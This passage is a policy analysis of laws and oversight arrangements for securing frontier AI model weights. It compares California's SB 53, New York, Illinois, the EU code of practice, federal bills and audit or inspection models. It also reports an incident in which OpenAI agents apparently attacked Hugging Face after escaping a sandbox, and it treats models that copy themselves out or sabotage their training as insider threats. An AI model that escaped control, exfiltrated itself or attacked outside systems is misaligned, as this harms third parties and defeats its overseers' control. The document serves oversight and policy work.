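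Nobody knows *t*. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) reports that experts' forecasts differ by orders of magnitude and that abilities can appear abruptly, so relying on an average date is dangerous. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the capability arrives in one year, a 50% chance that it takes four years and a 25% chance that it takes ten, which gives an average of 4.75 years. With the same three and a half years for building and checking, a rule based on the average could start 1.25 years from now, and the protection would be ready at the average date. But there is a 75% chance that the capability would arrive before then.

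It is better to work backwards from a date by which the capability is unlikely to have arrived. How unlikely it should be depends on the harm a theft would cause and the cost of having the protection in place too soon. If the capability took ten years to arrive, companies that had started today would have paid for more than six years of protection before they needed it for that capability, though it would have guarded their less dangerous models in the meantime.

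### Keeping the rule up to date

A rule written this early will contain mistakes. Lawmakers have several ways to make it easier to correct, and each can fail.

Lawmakers can set the goal in the law and let an agency write the technical standards. ARI argues that a federal law needs this because Congress can take years to amend a statute, even when most people agree on the change. The agency should be able to adjust which developers and models the law covers, as well as what the developers must do. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that NIST, national laboratories and several other agencies define hazard levels for AI, each with its own safeguards, as the government already does for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. These bodies would have six months to publish the levels. That seems optimistic, since TSA needed more than a year to get its technical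 measures for pipelines right, and pipelines are much better understood than AI.

An agency can also neglect its standards, as happened with the cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, or quietly weaken them when a new government takes office. Lawmakers can guard against neglect by writing into the law a basic standard that applies until the agency replaces it.

Phased levels give companies time to comply. A law might require SL3 within a year and SL4 two years later. Belfield describes a similar path, in which companies first tell the government how they protect their weights, then strengthen those protections as models improve. Companies can plan around fixed dates, and manufacturers of secure hardware can expect customers. But setting the dates requires guessing how fast AI will advance. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that if AI greatly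 speeds up its own development, governments will have much less time to adapt, so a schedule that looks strict today could prove too slow. Each new phase also gives companies another chance to lobby for a delay. American defence suppliers won a suspension four months before their outside assessments were due to begin.

A scheduled review forces someone to look at the rule again, but the rule may not change. Under SB 53, a state agency reports every year on whether key definitions need updating, but the legislature can ignore its advice. ARI thinks this may be good enough in California, where legislators pass hundreds of bills a year, but not in Congress. In the EU, the Commission can change the compute threshold itself, though *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the law has no formula for adjusting it automatically.

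A formula could raise the threshold without requiring officials to decide each time. A threshold that doubled every six months would keep pace with the frontier as long as the past trend continued, but if the trend stopped, it would keep rising until the rule covered nobody. It might be safer to change the threshold only after a review, and to require the agency to publish its reasons if it leaves the threshold unchanged.

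Lawmakers can also write duties in advance that take effect only after a defined event, such as a confirmed theft of weights or a test result showing that a model can break into well-defended networks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) favours thresholds that trigger prepared plans, so that nobody has to invent a response during a crisis. Writing the duties early would avoid the hurried drafting that followed the pipeline attack. Conditional duties may also be easier to pass, because companies that consider the event unlikely have less reason to fight them.

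The hard part is defining the event. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* gives the example of pandemic flu, which topped Britain's list of national risks from 2008 to 2020. The plans didn't cover a disease that people could spread without symptoms, and they worked badly against COVID-19. An AI incident could fit a rule written in advance just as poorly. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* describes a hypothetical model that copies itself out of a company's systems but then fails to improve itself. Officials might spend days arguing about whether this met the law's definition of an emergency while the copy kept running.

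Somebody also has to declare that the event has happened. If the developer decides, it can avoid an expensive duty by staying uncertain. The law should give the decision to a named official who can act on strong suspicion, subject to a quick right of appeal. Even then, the event can trigger only duties that a company can carry out at short notice. A developer can stop copying its weights or disconnect a data centre that afternoon, but it can't construct a secure building that quickly.

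## Security duties that bind frontier developers now

As of December 2026, no American law aimed at frontier AI sets a minimum standard for protecting model weights. California requires the largest developers to publish a security plan and follow it. New York will do the same from January 2027, and Illinois from January 2028. The European Union requires an adequate level of protection regardless of what a company commits to in its plan, and it has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

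### The companies' own frameworks

The American laws build on safety frameworks that developers first published voluntarily. In these frameworks, companies describe how they test their models for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find any. The frameworks commonly include measures to protect model weights. Before the laws, a company that broke these commitments risked little more than embarrassment.

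*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, explains that California can now fine the largest developers for failing to follow their own published frameworks. What a developer includes in its framework, and the exact wording it uses, therefore matter much more than they did.

California could, for example, penalise OpenAI for missing the deadline in its new 30-minute rule for severe alerts if the company wrote that rule into its framework. If the rule appears only in a separate announcement, OpenAI could probably drop it without breaking the law, although it still couldn't mislead the public about how it manages catastrophic risks.

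If a binding framework excluded the most skilled state attackers, as Anthropic's August risk report did, a theft by those attackers wouldn't show that the company had violated the framework.

Outside ratings, such as RAND's disputed assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic, measure how secure a company is, while a court would ask whether the company kept its security promises. If two companies were both at SL3, their models would be equally safe from theft, but the one that had promised SL4 would be breaking its promise while the one that had promised SL2 would not.

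A developer can also change the commitments in its framework. California requires it to publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification, but the new version can be less strict. A company that finds a control too expensive can remove it and explain why, as long as it follows the old version until the change takes effect.

### California: a plan that the company must follow

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so developers can't stay under the threshold by counting only pre-training.

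Only large frontier developers, those that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must publish a framework. Their affiliates' revenue counts, so a company can't avoid the duty by putting its AI research in a subsidiary that earns nothing, though an independent start-up with no sales is exempt. The legislature acknowledged in the law's opening findings that smaller companies' models might become dangerous too, and that it might then need to pass more legislation.

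A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing its approach to ten topics. The seventh, which is the main security duty, is protecting "unreleased model weights" against "unauthorized modification or transfer" by "internal or external parties."

The word "modification" in this item means that a plan has to address tampering as well as theft, and "internal" means that it has to address dishonest employees. But the item doesn't specify which attackers the company must be able to stop or which controls it must install. It also doesn't cover research secrets or poisoned training data.

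The law doesn't define "unreleased", which could cause trouble. When customers use a model through a website, the model is on the market but its weights are still on the developer's servers. The sensible reading is that weights remain unreleased until the developer publishes them, since otherwise the duty would end just as a model became well known and more attractive to thieves. A developer in court might argue that the weights count as released once customers can use the model.

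Containment falls under the tenth topic, which covers catastrophic risks from a company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. A company could write a plan for disasters on this scale and pay little attention to a smaller escape like the one that reached Hugging Face.

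The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. The law doesn't explain how to count violations. If a framework allows 20 people to copy the weights and an inspector finds that 25 can, that could be one violation, or five, or a new one every day. If it counts as one, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would owe at most 0.01% of that revenue, and a developer saving $20 million a year by ignoring the limit would still save far more than it paid.

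*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, since they have most of the expertise, and collects evidence for later laws.

This is a reasonable way to learn about methods that nobody has settled yet, such as how to vet engineers well enough to stop a foreign spy. It does less to justify having no minimum requirements at all. Security engineers have recommended a second proof of identity for sensitive systems for years, so the state doesn't need more evidence before requiring it. The public also learns less about security than about most other topics from published plans, because a developer may redact whatever would help an attacker.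 That exception is necessary, but outsiders may see only the vaguest part of the plan as a result.

### New York and Illinois: nearly the same duty, later

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment brought the act much closer to California's law. It adopted the $500 million revenue threshold and cut both maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

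The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027. It applies to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. Its item on weight security is worded the same as California's, but New York's law requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California's law requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. A paragraph promising industry-leading protection might therefore meet California's requirement but be too vague for New York's.

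New York created an office within its financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, with the power to write rules for carrying out the act. The office could probably specify how much detail a plan needs, but a detailed plan can still be weak. It is less clear that the office could require a particular level of security, because the extra requirements the act mentions all concern reporting or publishing information.

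Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Its thresholds and its wording on weight security are the same as California's. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027, but large developers don't have to publish or follow a framework until January 1, 2028, when yearly audits by an independent firm also begin. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how developers manage it has no later start date, so it seems to apply from the beginning of 2027, a year before developers must have a security plan.

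Both states also require large developers to register before they develop or operate a frontier model there. The developers must name their main owners and give the state a contact. Registration doesn't protect model weights, but it gives officials a list of companies to ask about them, although that list won't include start-ups without revenue.

### The European Union: a minimum with room for argument

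The EU's AI Act covers more developers and has no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning risk on a large scale, if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. According to Kodama and Chen, any frontier company that has deployed such a model in the EU must meet the act's safety requirements unless the AI Office grants it a waiver.

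The lower threshold may soon cover too many models. The independent experts who led drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for these models, assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the strictest duties. They cited estimates that hundreds of models could be over the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise the threshold or let companies contest it quickly. Otherwise the AI Office could spend its time on models that few thieves would try to steal.

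The act requires an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The code explains some of what this means. Signing it is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety and security chapter. Meta hasn't, so it must show by other adequate means that it complies with the act, for instance by comparing its own measures with the code's. Kodama and Chen note that companies that don't sign may also face more requests for information.

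A company that signs the code must first set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do now and will probably be able to do later. The company must then adopt measures that meet the goal, including the controls listed in the code's fourth appendix. If it skips a listed control, it must achieve the same objective another way and justify the substitute to the AI Office.

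The minimum goal is close to that of RAND's SL3, but the controls are less exact.

| Subject | EU code of practice | RAND's suggestions for SL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers to stop | Non-state outsiders, insiders and other expected attackers | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| People with access | Keep the number limited; check permissions at least every six months | At most 20 people who can copy the weights and 50 who work with them directly |
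| Copies of the weights | A register of every device and location that stores them | A fixed number of copies, with several people approving each new one |
| Getting data out | Harden the software that can reach the weights, for example by limiting its output | Software that resists copying, a cap on output or a sealed room |
| Testing the defences | Frequent attempts to break in, "as appropriate" | An elite outside team with the system's code and an employee's login |

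Some of the code's controls go beyond SL3. For example, it calls for confidential computing, which RAND placed at SL4, but only "as appropriate". That phrase appears several times in the appendix, and a company could use it to avoid the most expensive measures. How strict the code is in practice will depend on whether the AI Office allows this.

The biggest uncertainty is whether developers must defend against state attackers. The code doesn't name them, but it requires a company to plan for any attacker it expects, and a leading developer would struggle to claim that it doesn't expect foreign intelligence services. If the company included them in its security goal, it would have to meet that goal, which Anthropic says no frontier developer can fully do yet. A developer might instead set a more modest goal and argue that it is adequate for its current models.

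The code lets companies phase in their security as a model becomes more capable, so a requirement could start only when the danger arrives. But the code also makes companies estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have now. The AI Office could compare that date with the time the company needs to build stronger protection, and object if the work will finish too late.

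Unlike the state laws, the code has specific measures for tampering and for misbehaving models. Companies must check training data for signs of interference and run models in sandboxes to reduce the risk that the models copy themselves out. The code treats a model that tries to steal its own weights or sabotage its training as an insider threat. These measures are still fairly general, and a sandbox can fail, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

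The next table compares the coverage of the laws with the four things that a frontier developer has to protect.

| What needs protection | The three state laws | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A published plan | A security goal and listed controls |
| Research secrets | No specific duty | No specific duty, though general network security helps |
| Integrity | A plan against unauthorised changes to the weights | Checks on training data; measures against sabotage by models |
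| Containment | A plan for catastrophic risks from internal use | Sandboxes, mainly to stop models from copying themselves out |

No law in the table deals directly with research secrets. This may be sensible for now, given how disruptive the strictest protections would be.

The EU's duties began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, 3% is €300 million, far more than California's maximum of $1 million.

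The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that companies whose models pose systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55, which contains the act's cybersecurity requirement. A company that had signed the code but done nothing else would have answered those questions poorly.

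The EU's power over developers depends on access to its market. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use only for research or prototyping before putting them on the market. The code also expects companies to manage risks during development, which helps cover models they plan to sell. The rules less clearly cover an internal prototype that a company never means to release, which is how OpenAI described the model behind the Hugging Face attack. California's law doesn't have this gap, because it applies once a company starts a large enough training run.

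Differences in coverage can leave a powerful model with little legal protection. In the table, each developer has one frontier model, and the state column is based on all three laws being fully in force.

| Developer | Must it follow a security plan under state law? | Must it meet the EU's minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁶ calculations, $2 billion in revenue, sells in the EU | Yes | Yes |
| 2 × 10²⁶ calculations, $300 million in revenue, sells in the EU | No | Yes |
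| 5 × 10²⁵ calculations, $2 billion in revenue, sells in the EU | No | Yes |
| 2 × 10²⁶ calculations, $2 billion in revenue, internal use only | Yes | Probably not |
| 2 × 10²⁶ calculations, no revenue, internal use only | No | Probably not |

The last developer is the most worrying because it might have a model as dangerous as anyone's, but with a small security team and no legal duty to write down how it protects the weights.

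### The federal government: strong powers but no security standard

In June 2026, an executive order called for a framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Participation would be voluntary, so a developer could decline without violating the order. The order also disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

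But the government could also apply pressure through export controls. On June 12, the Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Rasser used this shutdown to argue for something between inaction and a ban. Lawfare's article describes the combined result as a licensing system in practice.

Neither early access nor the export controls imposed a security duty, because neither specified how Anthropic must guard the weights on its own servers. Early access lets the government examine a model before customers get it, and the export controls affected who could use the models. If anything, early access adds another place where security could fail, so the government would need good security of its own.

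The June episode may still influence companies' behavior. A developer that has seen the government take a rival's best products off the market has a strong reason to cooperate, perhaps stronger than the threat of a $1 million fine. But it can't tell from the episode which security measures would help it avoid similar action. A published standard would be more useful to a company trying to do the right thing.

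Developers with defence contracts already have some binding federal duties. Those that handle sensitive military information must meet the same 110 requirements as other suppliers. These requirements protect the military's information, which doesn't normally include the weights of a commercial model.

Congress has several relevant bills before it, and none appears to have become law by early December 2026.

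| Proposal | What it would do | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Identify and punish foreign organisations that copy American models through distillation | Approved by a House committee, 43 to 0, in April 2026 |
| Schiff–Banks–Latta–Whitesides bill | Make it easier for companies to share information about distillation | Introduced in July 2026 |
| House proposal on kill switches | Require developers to be able to shut their systems down quickly | Introduced in July 2026 |
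| AI Cyber Defense Act | Have NIST write voluntary standards for preventing distillation | Proposed in October 2026 |

Of the proposals in the table, only the kill-switch proposal would directly impose a duty on developers, and it concerns stopping a model rather than protecting its weights. The other proposals deal with distillation.

SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress replaced the state laws with a weaker national one, developers could have fewer binding security duties than they do now.

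### A weak plan, faithfully followed

An imaginary developer has $2 billion in yearly revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ calculations, which it sells in Europe and all three states. Its framework covers the ten topics at length and describes its security honestly, and the company does exactly what the framework describes. The model's weights are stored unencrypted on an ordinary company server, protected by a password. All 800 of its researchers may copy them, and a manager reviews the list of who has access every two years.

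| Law | Does the company break it? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Probably not: it has published a plan and follows it | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not in 2026; probably not from January 2027 either, because the plan is detailed | None |
| Illinois's act | Not before 2028; probably not afterwards | None |
| EU AI Act | Very likely: the protection isn't adequate | 3% of turnover, or $60 million |
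| Federal law on frontier AI security | No: there is no standard to break | None |

California's attorney general would have one argument against a plan that leaves the weights open to 800 people. The law defines a framework as a set of protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, and such a plan hardly mitigates anything, so a court might accept that it isn't a framework. But the legislature chose to require a description of each company's approach, and a judge could easily conclude that describing a bad approach meets that requirement.

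In Europe, the company would find it much harder to defend itself. The code calls for encryption, a second proof of identity, a limit on how many people have access, and a review of their permissions at least every six months. If the company had signed the code, it would be breaking its commitments. If it hadn't, it would need to persuade the AI Office that a password was an adequate alternative.

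Suppose a criminal gang steals the weights. California could fine the company for breaking its plan or misleading the public, but the company has done neither. The theft would show that the plan was bad, but having a bad plan isn't a violation. Anyone the gang went on to harm might sue the company under ordinary liability law.

A second developer with the same revenue promises SL3 protection and says that no more than 20 people will be able to copy the weights. It installs nearly everything on RAND's list, but 25 people end up with permission to copy them. Its weights are far safer than the first company's, but only the second developer has broken California's law, and it could owe up to $1 million.

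A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the company to promise less. Customers, employees and journalists may push the other way, since a weak plan is embarrassing to publish. A company that sells in Europe also needs good security there, whatever it promises in California. But a developer that stays out of the European market and is willing to publish a weak plan can set its own standard as low as it likes.

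## Checking compliance and enforcing the rules

Outsiders have few ways to check whether a developer follows its published security plan. California's SB 53 had applied for seven months when Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said at an August 2026 hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with" the law, Mission Local reported. The problem extends beyond California. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, outsiders generally lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' security claims are accurate.

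### Six ways to check a company

| Method | What the checker sees | Who pays | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | Whatever the company's own staff look at | The company | Staff overstate compliance or don't look hard |
| Third-party audit | Records, systems and staff, often only a sample | Usually the company | The auditor wants repeat business or misses what it didn't sample |
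| Government inspection | Sites, plans and people that the law opens to inspectors | Taxpayers, or companies through fees | Too few inspectors, or too little expertise |
| Attack test by a government team | Whether that team can get in | Usually taxpayers | A failed attack doesn't rule out others |
| Resident examiners | Daily work, internal reports and decisions | Taxpayers, or companies through fees | Examiners grow too close to the company |
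| Whistleblowers | What their own jobs show them | Nobody, but they may lose their careers | Fear, or knowing only part of the story |

Under self-attestation, a company signs a statement that it meets the requirements. This costs the regulator almost nothing, and a false signature can support a later prosecution. But audits in health care and defence found that many organisations lacked the basic protections they were supposed to have.

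A third-party auditor is more objective, but usually has time to check only part of a large company. Audits are therefore more likely to find widespread carelessness than a single mistake, even though one mistake can be enough for a thief to steal a model's weights. If 5% of employee accounts have permissions they shouldn't have, an auditor who checks 60 accounts at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. But if a forgotten copy of the weights is on one of 10,000 servers, an auditor who checks 60 servers at random has only a 0.6% chance of finding it.

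Government inspectors don't depend on the company for their next contract. Mitch and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit sites, interview engineers and executives, and compare the security plan with what people do. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses reports from its licensees to decide where to look more closely. An AI regulator could visit every frontier developer if it could hire inspectors with the expertise to understand what they saw.

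An attack test checks security by trying to break in, so it doesn't rely on paperwork. The National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA already have teams that break into networks to find weaknesses, and some can use classified intelligence to imitate particular foreign hackers. Government teams can also spend longer on a test than private testers, who typically take two or three months. CISA's team once spent eight months on a single federal agency. Passing a test is still limited evidence of security, because a company that such a team could break into 30% of the time would pass four independent tests in a row 24% of the time.

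Resident examiners work inside the company all year. ARI describes how this might work at a fictional developer called Unicorn AI. A team of 10 to 12 federal examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervisors at the largest banks, can read internal test results and records of who warned whom about what. Because they are there every day, they notice when an evaluation that used to take six weeks is finished in two. They can't run the company or approve its research. The company has seven days to respond to a formal letter of findings.

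Examiners like these might have learned of the June 27, 2026 decision to let OpenAI's test continue. A yearly audit would not have caught it in time. But examiners who work alongside a company's staff for years may start to see problems the way the company does. Rotating them would help, although each new team would need time to learn the systems.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a company hides from its examiners. Mitch and colleagues would let employees report violations confidentially to the regulator and would ban retaliation. But strict secrecy inside a company limits what any one employee knows, so a sincere report may still be wrong. Reports are therefore most useful as a reason to inspect.

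### RAND's four models for AI

Mitch and colleagues combined these methods into four possible arrangements for American developers. None of them exists yet as a complete system.

| Model | What the developer does | Tiers | If it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Registers its models, assesses itself, submits a security plan for approval, then accepts inspections and regular reporting | Three, by training compute | Correction plan, fines, suspension, public naming |
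| Authorization for federal use | Passes an independent assessment, submits a plan, gets approval for a set period, then accepts monitoring | Three, by the sensitivity of government data and uses | Suspension or loss of approval |
| Industry certification | Registers its models, assesses itself, passes an outside audit and a committee review, then accepts monitoring | None | Correction plan, loss of certificate, public naming |
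| Self-regulation with government help | Chooses its own practices and can ask for help | None | Nothing |

The first model needs a new law and a regulator in the Commerce Department, with a five-member board that the president appoints and the Senate confirms. Developers in the top tier, above 10²⁶ calculations, would face regular audits and government attack tests, while those in the middle tier would face only a yearly audit. Developers below 10²³ would have to register and meet basic standards, but could certify themselves. A company that failed an inspection would typically get 30 days to fix a critical problem or 90 days to fix a moderate one, with monthly check-ins.

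The second approach builds on FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal agencies. Agencies can already use some OpenAI and Anthropic models through approved cloud services, but that approval doesn't require the full set of controls where the developers build the models. The new program would close this gap by requiring up to SL3 for models handling personal or financial data, SL4 for data such as law enforcement records, and SL5 for secret intelligence. If the leading companies are at about SL3, they would qualify only for the lowest tier. The government would then have to lower its standard or wait for the companies to improve their security.

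Under industry certification, developers would set up a consortium to write the standards, accredit auditors and settle disputes. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept the consortium's decisions. Developers know their own systems, and they may take rules more seriously if they helped write them. But they would also have a reason to write rules that are easy to meet, and a member that disliked a ruling could presumably leave.

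The fourth model has no enforcement. The government would help develop standards, share intelligence about attackers, test companies' defences and help vet their staff. IAPS's *After Mythos*, for example, proposes that the NSA's AI Security Center extend its voluntary threat-detection partnerships to frontier developers. Such help would benefit careful companies a lot, but any company could decline it, including careless ones.

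Mitch and colleagues rated the four models as follows.

| Model | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorization for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Light |

These ratings are judgments, because nobody has tried the approaches on AI developers and there are no breach rates or compliance costs to compare. They also aren't entirely consistent, since the same report elsewhere describes the burden of industry certification as moderate. The high rating for government enforcement assumes that Congress would pay for enough capable inspectors. A regulator with broad powers but only 60 overworked staff, like the health privacy regulator at its low point, might do worse than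 a well-run industry body.

Still, the order of the ratings seems right if the aim is to protect the public from a stolen AI model. The second and third models let a developer opt out, and the companies with the weakest security are the most likely to do so. Government help makes sense as a first step because it could begin without a new regulator. It would also remain useful under any of the other three models.

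### Audits in new laws and bills

Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large developers from January 2028. California's SB 53 has no such requirement. *Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer and colleagues, argues that California will need to strengthen its system for assessing developers.

The most detailed federal text is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in July. One of its two kinds of check is an annual audit. Large developers, defined as those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire an auditor to report whether they had substantially complied with their own frameworks.

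A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also need a licensed verification organisation. The organisation would judge whether the framework and the company's precautions were good enough, and report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. A company that faithfully followed a weak plan, such as one that protected its weights with only a single password, would pass the audit but should fail this verification.

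In both cases the company pays. The bill tries to protect the yearly auditor's independence by banning financial interests between auditor and company and forbidding payment that depends on the result, but the auditor will still want to be hired again the next year. The rules for verification organisations go further. The government could revoke an organisation's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had found the problem and the company had ignored its advice. The government could also order an extra assessment at any time to check earlier findings, which gives the organisation more reason to do its work properly.

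The bill's weakest part may be its standard, which would require verification organisations to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody can make that judgment nearly as precisely as an auditor can count the people who have permission to copy the weights. Two competent organisations could examine the same company and reach opposite conclusions, and the company could then hire the more optimistic one. Regulations would need to turn the standard into specific security tests.

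Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe it as the least prescriptive of three serious proposals before Congress in early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest by requiring government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The third, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

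Without waiting for Congress, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Hashim and colleagues. That gives developers about a month's notice. The Pentagon's certification program for suppliers ran short of assessors even after years of preparation, so developers may struggle to find auditors who know how to defend a model against spies. The July version of the FRONTIER Act was more realistic about the supply of auditors. Its verification duty would begin a year after the government had licensed the first organisation with capacity to take clients, and GAO would report each year on whether there were enough such organisations and how independent they were.

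### Outsiders inside the companies

Two developers have given outsiders internal access, though no law required it. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic compared them to resident bank examiners. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

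OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. In its second policy paper on democratic governance, published in October, the company had already called on governments to support independent assessments.

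These arrangements improve on a published promise because people outside the company can compare what it says with what it does. Unlike bank examiners, though, these outsiders have no legal authority behind them, and the company can ask them to leave. The four organisations at OpenAI are also better known for studying how models behave than for breaking into networks, so they may be much better placed to notice a model trying to escape than a spy copying its weights. A developer that wanted outsiders to vouch for its weight security would also need a different kind of specialist.

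*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a proposal from November 2026, would make resident examiners part of a government system. It cites the oversight of major banks and nuclear plants, and the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff inside weapons factories to watch the work. The examiners would check whether each developer had the safeguards that its models' hazard level required. The proposal therefore depends on prior agreement about the hazard levels, because examiners need a standard to judge whether safeguards are sufficient.

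### What the Hugging Face investigators could not examine

The review of the Hugging Face attack by METR and Redwood Research shows that invited investigators can learn a lot, though the terms of their invitation can also exclude a lot from their review. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of individual agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). There was so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

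OpenAI allowed the investigators to examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a shorter period, July 7 to 13, which is the week the investigators concentrated on. Both periods exclude the May warnings and the attack on OpenAI's own research systems that set off the July 19 alert.

The limits on subject mattered even more than the limits on dates. Mission Local reported that the investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident or its planned repairs. The June 27 decision to let the test continue fell within the 18 days, but judging whether it was reasonable was outside their remit. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI thought they had done a good job, but noted that their report hardly discussed "OpenAI's organizational failures". A security regulator would want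 to know about those failures most.

| Question | Could the METR and Redwood investigators examine it? |
|---|---|
| How did the agents organise the attack on Hugging Face? | Yes |
| Why did they attack? | Yes |
| What did OpenAI know in May? | No, outside the dates |
| Should staff have stopped the test on June 27? | No, outside the subject |
| Were OpenAI's safeguards adequate? | No, outside the subject |
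| Will its repairs work? | No, outside the subject |

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the review. It limited the public version to 30 quoted snippets of the agents' reasoning, while the private version contained more than 100. The investigators said that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for their experiments.

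METR needs good relations with the companies it studies, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting any investigators in the future. They acknowledged that this had affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but stood by their conclusions. There is no reason to doubt their honesty, but it doesn't remove the pressure. An inspector with a legal right to enter wouldn't face it, because access wouldn't depend on an invitation.

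OpenAI deserves some credit too. The investigators were originally due to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company also engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. But METR and Redwood didn't see that report before publication and weren't asked to confirm it, so their review doesn't verify OpenAI's account of its own conduct.

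METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the most serious incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). This access would help explain why a model misbehaved. Investigators would also need internal messages, alert records and interviews with decision-makers to explain why the company failed to stop it.

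### Auditors as a way in for spies

Every outsider who learns how a developer protects its models is another person whom a foreign state could bribe, threaten or hack. An audit firm with five frontier clients might hold a list of the weak points in all five, and a spy might find it easier to get into the firm than into any of the developers.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act let developers restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents, and require auditors to work on site. Subcontractors would have the same confidentiality duties as the organisation that hired them, and the government would have to provide a secure way to submit the assessments. The bill didn't mention background checks for auditors, though regulations could add them. Since RAND expects developers at SL3 to screen staff with access to the weights every six months, it would be strange to let an unscreened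 auditor see how the whole system works.

Auditors can also do most of their work without access to the weights. They can read permission lists and access logs, and compare hashes to see if anyone has changed a file. A team testing the defences could try to steal a dummy file of the same size as the weights. Inspections would then not increase the number of people who can copy the real weights.

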